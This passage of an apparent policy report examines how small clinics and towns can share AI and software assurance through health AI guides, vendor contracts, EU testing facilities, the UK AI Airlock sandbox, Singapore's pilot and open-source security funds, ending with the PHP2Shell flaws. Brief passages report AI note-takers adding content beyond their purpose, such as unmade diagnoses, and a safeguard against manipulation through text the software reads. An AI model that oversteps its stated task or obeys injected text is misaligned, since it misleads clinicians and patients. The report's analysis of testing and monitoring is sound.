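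In *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, 2026), seven experts from the United States and South Korea rated CHAI's guide and model cards against a Korean government guideline. CHAI's material scored 4 out of 5 for its tools, 5 for public access and 2 for operational maturity, or how far organizations have turned it into routine practice. The Korean guideline, which is backed by law, scored 3, 3 and 4 on the same measures. The experts rated documents and did not measure what happened in hospitals, so the scores show only that CHAI's tools were easier to obtain and less established.

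The Joint Commission built a voluntary certification on the guidance it published with CHAI in September 2025. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the certification as covering how an organization governs AI, not the individual products it uses, so a certified hospital could still run a poor sepsis alert. A small hospital can adapt templates to meet most of the guidance, such as privacy rules, training and error reporting. The performance checks are the hardest part for a site with 20 sepsis cases a year.

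CHAI's governance playbooks of May 2026 turn the guidance into steps, with a baseline set of controls for each size of organization. Shorter lists are realistic for small hospitals, but they are safe only if somebody else does the work they leave out. A bad alert harms a patient in a 25-bed hospital as much as one in a large center, and small hospitals with AI report about as many uses of it as large ones. In October 2026, according to its *News* page, CHAI added a playbook and common controls for intake, the stage when a hospital first reviews a proposed tool.

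| Instrument | What it covers | Who answers | Who checks the answers | Work left to a small adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | Product | Vendor | Coalition, mainly for completeness | Reading, follow-up questions, testing |
| GovAI Vendor Agreement | Vendor's duties for one purchase | Vendor, by signing | The buyer | Negotiating and enforcing |
| CHAI model card | Product | Developer | The buyer | Comparing its patients with those in the tests |
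| CHAI playbooks and intake controls | Organization's procedures | The hospital | The hospital | Carrying out the steps |
| Joint Commission certification | Organization | The hospital | Joint Commission | Building and documenting a program |

Baker Donelson also advises hospitals to put AI terms in their contracts, including notice of updates, commitments to validate, audit rights and the ability to pause or roll back a tool. A small hospital should probably ask first for notice of updates and the right to pause. Neither takes technical skill to use, and together they would let a hospital stop an AI note-taker on the same day an update makes its drafts worse.

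### The universities' older questionnaire

US universities have shared a vendor questionnaire since 2016. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, and its partners created the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). A vendor completes one spreadsheet about its security, mostly with yes-or-no answers and room for comments, and sends it to any university that asks. The spreadsheet calculates a score for each topic, so a small college without a security team can at least roughly compare vendors. The 2025 version added questions on privacy and AI.

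HECVAT also depends on vendors' honesty, but a university can ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines a company's security controls, and compare it with the vendor's answers. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies also rely on such certificates to check vendors' claims, but that no comparable scheme covers a model's accuracy or bias.

Closed questions also leave less room for advertising. GovRAMP's *AI Self Reporting Addendum*, for companies that sell cloud software to state and local governments, includes a question about whether administrators can switch off the AI features. A town clerk can check that answer in a few minutes during a demonstration. The FactSheet would be more useful to small towns if more of its fields worked this way, with separate boxes for the number of test cases, the test date and the error rate, so that a blank would be obvious.

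### Whether contracts change

Missing contract terms can let harmful errors go unnoticed. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The Federation of American Scientists found that neither the original $52 million contract nor the $78 million contract for its replacement had meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits. The federation argues that such terms could have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate, though someone at the state would have had to use them.

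Sacramento County now has its own copy of the FactSheet, *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, and the City and County of San Francisco added AI provisions to its standard contracts in January 2026. San Francisco staff were among the coalition's early working-group members, but it is unclear whether the city drew on the coalition's wording. Each government that rewrites a clause makes it harder to argue that vendors face one common demand. The coalition has counted the contracts that members share, but not how many include its Vendor Agreement. No study has compared how products perform under contracts with and without the agreement.

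Larger buyers also meet resistance. The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, proposed a standard AI clause and then took more time to hear from industry. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' group, warned in its *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that the clause could discourage its members from using AI at all. Twenty towns have far less to offer vendors than the federal government, which spends nearly $700 billion a year on goods and services. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands on transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or end them. A group of small towns would do better to agree on two or three terms that every town will require for any purchase, such as a named test with a minimum score and notice before each update, than to send vendors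 a long addendum that each town is ready to drop.

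## Public testbeds and regulatory sandboxes

A contract can require a vendor to pass a named test, and governments pay for some of this testing through testbeds and regulatory sandboxes. A testbed is a facility where developers or users try a system under realistic conditions before wide use, for example by measuring how often it makes mistakes on a hospital's records. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the trial of a new product under agreed terms, and officials also work out how the law applies to it.

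### How a European testing facility works

The European Union has the largest group of public testbeds for AI, called Testing and Experimentation Facilities. TEF-Health covers health care, agrifoodTEF covers farming and food, AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing, and CitCom.ai covers cities. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and together they have more than €220 million, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. Half of each budget comes from an EU program and the rest from national, regional or other funds, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*. The facilities have sites in 16 countries.

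Public testbeds such as TEF-Health serve companies whose products have worked in a laboratory but are not yet ready for daily use.

1. The company fills in a one-page application online and picks from a catalogue of 346 services.
2. A hospital, university or research institute that offers the service quotes a price, and the two sign a contract.
3. The provider supplies the data, equipment and staff. HUmani, a group of five Belgian hospitals, prepares patient data and has its clinicians and IT staff try products inside its own computer systems. The Charité hospital in Berlin has a simulation center of 1,600 square meters.
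4. Staff measure what the company ordered, such as accuracy, fairness between groups of patients, cybersecurity or ease of use.
5. The company receives an evaluation report.

The company keeps the rights to what the test produces, according to TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reproduces the Commission's answers to applicants. The Commission encouraged the facilities to involve eventual users in designing tests, but did not intend the facilities to replace the bodies that certify products.

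The Commission also said that small firms would pay nothing and larger firms would pay list prices. In practice, prices for small firms vary by country and call for applications. TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026) gives these prices for Belgium.

| Service | Provider | Full price | Price for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and validating an AI model | CETIC, a research center | €1,144 a day | €858 a day |
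| Evaluating a model's performance | Multitel, a research center | €1,000–1,300 a day | €700–1,000 a day |
| AI evaluation or monitoring | VITO, a research institute | €175 an hour | €0–100 an hour |
| Clinical validation | HUmani | €63–265 an hour | €48–202 an hour |
| Biostatistics | HUmani | €265 an hour | €202 an hour |

At these rates, 20 days of testing at CETIC would cost a small firm €17,160 instead of €22,880. The discount counts as state aid. In Belgium, a firm that has already received more than €300,000 of such aid from the country in three years has to pay the full price. In France, the Health Data Hub's *TEF Health Call 2026* (2026) offered to help small firms design and run validation studies for free. AI-MATTERS also offers free tests to small manufacturers' suppliers and start-ups, according to Barbieri's *TEF* (2025).

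### What the European facilities have delivered

TEF-Health's *Impact* reports 158 contracts with 100 organizations. Of the 98 whose size it recorded, 95% were small or medium-sized firms. Only 23 of the contracts were with a tester in another country.

The page also reports that products gained an average of 0.9 technology readiness levels per contract. The scale runs from 1, for a basic idea, to 9, for a system that works in daily use. It measures how close a product is to the market, not its accuracy or safety. A product could move up a level after a test that found many errors, if the company then fixed them.

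The project's budget was at least €40 million, which comes to at least about €250,000 for each of its 158 contracts. That overstates the cost of a test, because the money also paid for equipment and data that later customers can use. The five-year project began in January 2023, according to the Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health*, so it has about a year left to sign more contracts. The Commission required every applicant to plan how its facility would keep operating without EU money, a problem that most of the US extension centers for electronic records did not solve.

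Few published evaluations of these facilities measure results. AgrifoodTEF reviewed ten services that help companies with ethical, legal and social questions, using customer feedback, workshops and its own staff's assessments. It described the findings as preliminary and warned against generalizing from them. In an interim evaluation, the Commission asked it for a better organized training catalogue with clearer learning objectives. No public study appears to compare products that went through a facility with similar ones that did not, so it is unknown whether the tests made products safer.

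### National sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox. A company and the national authority agree on a plan, the company develops and tests its system under supervision, and the authority writes an exit report that the company can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines for breaking the Act during the trial but remains liable for any harm to others. Small firms get priority and pay nothing unless the authority has exceptional costs to recover.

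The EU AI Act originally gave member states until August 2, 2026 to set up regulatory sandboxes. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, moved the deadline to August 2, 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox, with priority for small and slightly larger firms. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written when the amendment was still a proposal, expected that sandbox to open in 2028.

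Few countries were ready for the first deadline. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, according to European Parliament research service figures cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Five countries were building one, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox has accepted 12 high-risk systems. In July 2026, Shaping Tomorrow still described most of the EU as having nothing.

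Regulators and companies also run trials outside this scheme. AgrifoodTEF has collected examples from seven countries, including trials of self-flying drones and virtual fences for livestock. It supplies test sites and expertise for such trials but has no legal authority over them.

The amendment also makes it easier to test high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from a trade group for small developers that lobbied for parts of the amendment, welcomes this change and the EU-level sandbox. It expects them to help companies in regulated fields such as health care reduce their risks, if the sandbox proves accessible. A company that tests outside a sandbox could ask a clinic or town to host the trial. The AI Act requires the developer to tell the host everything relevant to the host's decision and to sign an agreement with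 it dividing their responsibilities. A host without technical staff would need help to judge that agreement, perhaps from a hub.

### The AI Airlock in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, which has published much more than the EU's schemes. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 40 developers applied to the pilot, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025. The agency accepted five, and four finished. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products chosen from 51 applications, 76% of which came from small or very small companies.

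| Phase | Product | Purpose | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Philips AutoImpression | Radiology reports | An AI judge may repeat the errors of the AI it checks |
| Pilot | AutoMedica SmartGuideline | Answers from clinical guidelines | No invented content in answers to 436 questions, against 23 cases from a baseline model |
| Pilot | OncoFlow | Cancer care | Regulators, clinicians and patients need different explanations |
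| Pilot | Newton's Tree FAMOS | Monitoring of AI tools | Signs of over-reliance on AI at one of two hospitals |
| 2 | TORTUS | Note-taking | Notes can go beyond the product's stated purpose |
| 2 | Numan's Nu and Aegis | Weight-loss support | Features that are harmless alone can together turn a wellness product into a medical device |
| 2 | NHS England's Safe Summarisation | Hospital discharge summaries | Monitoring results can decide whether an update goes ahead |
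| 2 | Eye2Gene | Detecting genetic eye disease | Alarm thresholds are hard to set for rare diseases |
| 2 | DeepX AI | Sorting skin lesions by urgency | A good average can hide failures in some groups of patients |
| 2 | PANProfiler Colorectal | Cancer tests from tissue slides | Rules do not make clear when an improved version needs a new review |
| 2 | Octopath | Cancer tests from tissue slides | Pathologists may be an imperfect standard, since the AI marked 32% more dividing cells |

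The agency used three settings. In simulations, experts discussed a product in a workshop. In virtual tests, developers ran it on controlled data. In "real-world" tests, they ran it where it would be used, but on past or artificial data and without affecting anyone's care. In the second phase, only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went beyond the workshops.

Developers ran all of the second phase's virtual and real-world tests and analyzed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, though the agency helped to design the tests. The figures are therefore not assurance. SmartGuideline had no failures in 436 questions, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7% on similar questions, and higher on questions of a different kind.

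The tests of TORTUS are the most useful to a clinic, because AI note-takers are among the tools that small sites adopt most. The product's stated purpose is to document the visit. About 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content outside that purpose without its safeguards, compared with 20% with them on. Such content could include a suggested diagnosis that the clinician never made. A clinic could ask any note-taker vendor how often this happens and check a sample of its own notes.

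TORTUS also showed why a test on simulated cases can mislead. One of its safeguards blocks attempts to manipulate the software through the text it reads. This safeguard worked well in virtual tests, where testers tried such manipulation, but had no significant effect in the real-world test, because ordinary users do not try to manipulate their note-taking software. A second safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both kinds of test.

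Workshop participants warned that clinicians check drafts less carefully as they learn to trust them. They suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each draft and how much they edit it. Aaron Grigg at Grande Ronde Hospital wanted the editing figure for the same reason. A small hospital can cite the UK agency's work when asking its vendor for that figure, since the vendor's software can record edits automatically.

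Woodnewton, an outside research agency, evaluated the second phase through interviews, surveys and observation. Participants were satisfied with the workshops and the open discussion with regulators, though some found the sessions too theoretical or dominated by people who knew the regulations best. They wanted less administration, a clearer idea of the time commitment and, above all, for the findings to become official guidance. Woodnewton assessed how well the program ran but did not measure whether it made any product safer for patients.

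Technical experts also said testing should take six to twelve months, but candidates had about five. EU rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply from December 2, 2027, according to ACT. A company that enters a national sandbox on the August deadline would have four months before then, which is also less than the experts recommended.

In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in health care, which drew on the Airlock's work. In *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA promised draft guidance by December on how developers can update approved AI devices. It also opened a third phase of the Airlock, which concentrates on monitoring after launch. Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026) reports a budget of £1.2 million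 a year until 2029. That is far less than TEF-Health's budget, partly because developers do most of the testing.

In November, the agency worked with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on what treatments and technologies to use, to add a sandbox for mental health tools. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research that 37% of adults have used a chatbot for their mental health. Only some of those chatbots are medical devices. The agency has no authority over products that are not devices, even when clinics use them, a difficulty that also arose in the Airlock's second phase.

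### Singapore's pairing of users and testers

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which focused on organizations that use AI rather than those that sell it. According to IMDA, the pilot paired 17 organizations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

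AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the pilot's strict entry rules. The application had to be live or about to go live. The tester had to come from outside the organization that built or deployed it, and had to test how the application performed instead of reviewing paperwork. The test had to cover the whole application, not just the language model inside it. A hospital's chatbot may combine a well-tested model with an outdated list of clinic hours, and testing the model alone would miss that error.

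The organizers published a main report and all 17 case studies in May 2025, about three months after the launch. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that they concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. This matches the evidence on AI judges, so a small organization could not run such a test with software alone.

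The organizers also turned the lessons into a free starter kit of voluntary guidelines. The consultation version covered four risks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*: invented content, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to deliberate attacks. The pilot continues as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Despite its name, it works mainly as a matching service for technical tests, so it is closer to a testbed than to the Airlock.

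### What US federal programs offer

No US federal program appears to test AI products on behalf of clinics or towns as of early December 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to having the expertise, but its Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly evaluates the most advanced models, with an emphasis on national security. NIST has also tested applications with ordinary users in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI program. In the first round, people tried applications that planned meals, gave directions or discussed television shows without giving away the plot. A town could use the same method to test its own chatbot, but it could not rely on NIST's results.

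Other programs have narrower audiences. In 2025, the General Services Administration opened a platform where federal agencies, but not towns, can try models from several companies. In December 2025, the FDA announced a pilot that lets makers of some digital health devices offer them to certain Medicare patients before authorization while collecting performance data. The pilot resembles a sandbox, and clinics may come across it when they use the devices, but it is the manufacturers who apply.

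The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended sandboxes or centers of excellence around the country where companies and researchers could try AI tools if they openly shared data and results. That condition would make such centers more useful to small adopters than the EU's facilities. Some states, including Utah and Texas, have set up their own sandboxes, but these mainly offer companies relief from state rules.

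### When clinics and towns benefit

In Interreg Central Europe's *Agrifood TEF* (2025), Raffaele Giaffreda, a scientist at an Italian research institute, says agrifoodTEF exists to give technology companies a place to test products before they reach the market. Most public facilities have this purpose, so their results reach buyers only indirectly. For example, a clinic considering an AI tool for skin lesions that a company has tested at an EU facility would have to know that the test took place, get the report from the company, and check whether the test patients resembled its own. Selective publication is a problem at publicly funded facilities as well as private laboratories.

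| | EU testing facilities | AI Act sandboxes | AI Airlock | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Developers | Developers, who may bring a user of the product | Developers, including NHS England | Users of AI and testers |
| Who runs the test | A hospital, university or institute | The developer, under supervision | The developer | An outside tester |
| Who sees the result | The developer | The developer and the authority, and the public if both agree | Everyone, through published reports | Everyone, through case studies |

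In Singapore's pilot, each of the 17 organizations had an outside firm test the AI application it was using, which is what a small adopter needs. Other organizations had only the case studies. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, these covered ten industries, or fewer than two cases per industry on average. A town of 6,000 people would be unlikely to find one that matched its chatbot. It could use the four risks in the starter kit to plan its own test, but it would learn little from another organization's error rate.

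NHS England, which helps run the health service, had a different role in the Airlock because it brought its own product, a tool that drafts discharge summaries. It tested a plan for monitoring the tool on a data platform that hospitals share. Staff would track how often drafts contain made-up information or leave information out, and any change to the tool's instructions or underlying model would have to pass the same checks. One team could do this for many hospitals, including small ones with no data scientist. However, NHS England would be monitoring its own tool, and a problem in one small hospital's notes could be hidden by the average, as it would be in a national registry.

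Staff at one of the two hospitals that tried FAMOS learned that readers might be relying too much on the AI. The MHRA lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and inexperience as contributing factors. The test covered only 180 reports, so the finding justifies a closer look but doesn't prove over-reliance. Staff at other hospitals may behave differently, but those hospitals can run the same check.

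Cities can take part by hosting tests. Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026) explains that companies can test products on traffic management platforms and digital twins, which are computer models of real places. A city that hosts a trial sees how the product handles its own streets. Small towns rarely have such systems, so the trials will probably happen in larger cities, where traffic is different.

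The EU does have a service for buyers. European Digital Innovation Hubs offer "test before invest", which lets an organization try a finished product in its own setting before paying for it. The Commission wanted the testing facilities' results to reach local organizations through these hubs. AgrifoodTEF says it tests products before they go on sale, while the hubs help small firms and farmers adopt them. It also trains hub staff. A hub that received the facility's report could spend its time on local questions, such as whether a milking robot suits a particular barn. But the company whose product was tested owns the results, so the hub needs its permission to use them.

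A later call, CORDIS's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) for the energy sector*, went further, stating that the facility should be open to everyone, "especially end users", who should take part closely. Involving users in the design of a test makes it more realistic but does not by itself give other users the results.

A public funder could require a company to publish a short summary of its results in return for the discount. At CETIC's rates, the discount on a 20-day test is worth €5,720. A company that expected publication to lose it more than that in sales would pay the full price. If the test were free, as in the French call, the company would give up €22,880 by refusing, so more companies would agree to publish. Those with the worst results would probably still refuse, unless they had to agree before the test began.

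## Foundations that maintain open-source security and safety tools

Anyone may read, test and repair open-source software, whereas companies that test a product at a public facility can keep the results private. Small organizations depend on a great deal of open-source software, mostly without having chosen it. A town's website, for example, may run on the programming language PHP and encrypt residents' logins with OpenSSL, a library of code that other programs reuse. The town's one IT employee could read the source code of both, but would need specialist skills and months of work to find a flaw. If a foundation pays someone to find and fix the flaw, each town using the software only has to install the new version.

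### Heartbleed and the first shared fund

In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. One feature of the software let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, along with the message's length, and getting the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the secret key that protected the site's traffic.

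Roughly half a million websites had the flaw, and fixing it took a few lines of code. According to the security firm TrustedSec, attackers used the flaw to break into Community Health Systems, a US hospital chain, and take data on 4.5 million patients.

When the Heartbleed bug was disclosed in April 2014, OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained it, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the world's online commerce relied on it. Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative with about a dozen technology companies. Each company promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for OpenSSL developers, an audit of its code, and work on other neglected projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation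 started in 2020, took over the initiative's work.

### How critical projects are chosen

OpenSSF had 117 member organizations in 2025, including cloud providers, banks and universities. It writes standards, runs free courses and maintains security tools. Its sister project, Alpha-Omega, makes most of the grants. Alpha-Omega says Google and Microsoft started it with $5 million in February 2022. Its grants rose from $2.8 million in 2023 to nearly $4.5 million in 2024, when they helped staff security teams at ten organizations (Alpha-Omega, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025).

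As OpenSSF describes the original design, "Alpha" gives tailored help to the most critical projects, and "Omega" runs automated checks on at least 10,000 others. Omega's analysts sort the results and report serious flaws to maintainers in confidence. To choose the critical projects, a working group combines expert opinion, a Harvard study of which open-source packages companies use most, and a number called the Criticality Score. OpenSSF calculates this score every month for 500,000 projects. The original formula is

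score = Σ w × [log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))] / Σ w

where S is a project's value on one of ten signals, T is the value that earns full marks, and w is the signal's weight. The number of other projects that depend on the software and the number of contributors have the largest weights. Most of the other signals measure activity, such as how often people change the code.

This design can miss projects like OpenSSL in 2014. Suppose two libraries each have 100,000 other projects depending on them. One has 500 contributors who change it daily, and the other has two contributors who last touched it a year ago. With plausible values for the other signals, the busy library scores about 0.9 and the quiet one about 0.4. The quiet one probably needs help more, so the working group cannot rely on the score alone.

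### What an audit involves

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) organizes many security audits of open-source projects. In 2025, 49 projects benefited from its audits, which eight security firms carried out with money from ten funders, according to OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

1. The organizer, the maintainers and the auditors agree which parts of the code to examine, because few budgets cover a whole program.
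2. The auditors write a threat model, which sets out who might attack the software, what they could control and what they would gain.
3. They read the riskiest code and run automated tests. One common method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones crash it.
4. They report each flaw privately to the maintainers, with a severity rating and instructions for reproducing it.
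5. The maintainers fix the flaws, and the auditors check the fixes.
6. The organizer publishes the report once users can install the repaired version.

During 2025, Alpha-Omega counted 132 findings with security impact from 15 OSTIF audits. Of these, 96 were low severity or informational, 26 were medium, and 10 were critical or high.

### Shared tools for signing and scoring software

An audit protects a town only if the town installs the code the auditors examined. Attackers can replace a package with a malicious copy. Developers guard against this by signing their releases, but traditional signing requires them to protect a secret key for years, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything.

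Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, removes the need for that key. The developer logs in through an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that expires after about ten minutes. Software uses the certificate to sign a digital fingerprint of the release and records the signature in a public log. The user's software checks that the fingerprint matches, the expected developer signed it, and the log contains the entry. The number of unique identities in the log each month rose from 5–6 million in January 2025 to 14–15 million in September, according to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

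A signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't protect against a mistake like Heartbleed, which OpenSSL's own developers released. It also fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, as happened in 2025 to packages with billions of weekly downloads. Many package registries now offer trusted publishing, a related protection that lets a project release software without storing a password in its build system.

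Another OpenSSF tool, Scorecard, automatically rates a project's security habits from 0 to 10. It checks, for example, whether a second person reviews changes, whether the project uses fuzzing, and whether known flaws remain unfixed. A town choosing between two website plug-ins could compare their scores in minutes. A project with a high score can still contain a serious flaw, because the scores cover habits. A volunteer who works alone loses marks for code review because no one else is there to do it.

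### What the 2025 results show

OpenSSF reports that Alpha-Omega invested $5.8 million in 14 critical projects in 2025 and completed more than 60 audits and engagements. OpenSSF separately reports that security work on more than 60 critical projects produced 52 fixed vulnerabilities, six threat models and five fuzzing frameworks.

Dividing $5.8 million by 52 does not give the cost per fix, because OpenSSF does not attribute the 52 fixes to the $5.8 million and much of Alpha-Omega's money pays for other things. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business and one of the funders, the 2025 grants helped Rust's package registry deploy trusted publishing, helped Python's registry improve its detection of malicious packages, and let the FreeBSD operating system move to a version of OpenSSL supported until 2030. Each of these changes protects many users but might not appear in a count of fixed flaws.

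The 52 fixes show that paid specialists found real problems and maintainers repaired them. The count does not indicate how serious the flaws were, whether attackers would have found them, or how many remain. A project with few findings may have good code or may have had a shallow audit.

Two independent audits of the same code could help to answer the last question. If one team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the total is roughly

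N ≈ a × b / c

If two teams audit the same code and one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Funders rarely pay for two audits of the same code, but AI tools could make a second one cheap.

GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports figures for a separate fund run by GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. The fund supported 138 projects, which published 191 CVEs, or entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This is more than three times OpenSSF's 52, but it counts published rather than fixed flaws and covers different projects.

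### AI-written vulnerability reports

Security researchers used to spend weeks finding a flaw and writing it up. AI models now do both quickly, which helps both defenders and attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found and validated more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source code. Maintainers have also received large numbers of poor reports. According to AWS, some projects have stopped accepting outside contributions.

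PHP security team member Alexandre Daubois wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) that the team had published 15 CVEs since July 1 and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not reproduce or did not describe a vulnerability. By these figures, about one report in eight led to a published flaw, though several reports can describe the same flaw and a backlog remains. If each of the 106 took three hours to check, checking them took about eight weeks of one person's time. Some were still useful because they pointed to ordinary bugs or ways to make PHP more robust.

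AI reduces the work of writing a security report much more than the work of checking one. Daubois noted that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real one. The team therefore uses an OpenAI system called Daybreak Red to help test whether a claimed attack works and to group reports that share a cause, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. Few volunteer projects could get access to such a restricted system on their own. PHP also had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega.

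In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help with this problem, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage. The donors were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and DeepMind share a parent company, so the money came from five corporate groups, most of which sell the AI models that find the flaws.

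The sum is about twice what Alpha-Omega gave out in 2025. Spread evenly over 10,000 projects, it would come to $1,250 each, or about 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. It can do more if it pays for tools that many projects share, or for staff at the few projects that matter most. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, warned in the announcement that grant money alone would not solve the problem. He thought OpenSSF's staff and projects could help maintainers sort the reports.

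Neither organization appears to have published a breakdown of the spending as of early December 2026. The best-documented recent example of Alpha-Omega's support is PHP's Ecosystem Security Team, which began in May. According to Barron (2026), *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, an Alpha-Omega grant established the team and paid for a developer who joined in September to handle the influx of reports. It is unclear whether that money came from the March donation. According to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth*, OpenSSF has also taken in OSS-CRS, an AI system that finds and patches flaws, but this does not mean the grant paid for it.

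### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites, including those of many small organizations. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. The more serious one involved the limit on how much memory a request may use. If a request reached the limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run their own code on the server, in some setups without logging in.

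The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the delay. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had paid for an audit in 2024, which OSTIF organized and the firm Quarkslab carried out. While fixing a problem the audit had found, a developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem. Nobody could show a working attack, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older code or requiring outside developers to change many add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation called this a "structural failure" of both the decision process and the team's resources.

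On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with AI tools under an OpenAI program, showed that the attack worked. OpenAI reported the same cause that day. The PHP Foundation then made the repair its top priority, with people working on it full time, including weekends. The most dangerous problem had remained after the 2024 audit, so a count of the vulnerabilities fixed since then would have given a misleading impression of success.

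Maintainers gave large web hosts the fix in advance so they could protect their customers before attackers learned the details. The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on October 20, a day before the release. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the patches came out. Still, Whittaker judged on October 30 that the secret had largely been kept and that no first wave of mass hacking had followed (2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). He attributed this partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Damage may have grown later, as a headline on November 4 described the exploit as ravaging servers (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*).

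What a small site had to do depended on who ran its server.

| Situation of the site | What shared maintenance provided | What the site still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting company manages the server | Patches for large hosts before the release | Confirm that the host had installed the fix |
| Own server, supported version of PHP | A free fix on October 21 | Install it quickly |
| Own server, older PHP from a Linux distributor that still maintains it | Possibly the distributor's own fix | Find out whether one exists and install it |
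| Own server, older PHP that nobody maintains | Nothing | Move to a newer version and repair whatever breaks |

The last two groups are large. The day before the release, the scanning company Modat found 4.4 million PHP services on the internet. About 79% of those whose version it could identify ran a branch that PHP no longer supports, according to Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026). Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* confirms that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. Some of those servers may be safe because distributors such as Ubuntu patch older versions themselves.

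Version numbers also don't reliably show whether a server has the fix. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) notes that a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still reports version 8.3.6, which looks vulnerable. A town's IT employee who checked only that number would raise a false alarm, while one who accepted a contractor's word might miss a real problem. A hub or state agency could help by scanning its members' sites and calling those that haven't updated.

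Another critical flaw became public two days after the October release. On November 19, PHP fixed seven critical vulnerabilities, one of which arose from an incomplete PHP2Shell repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Sites that had just made an emergency update needed another within a month. Managed hosting is the most useful form of pooling for a town without a server administrator, because the hosting company handles these updates with little effort from the town.

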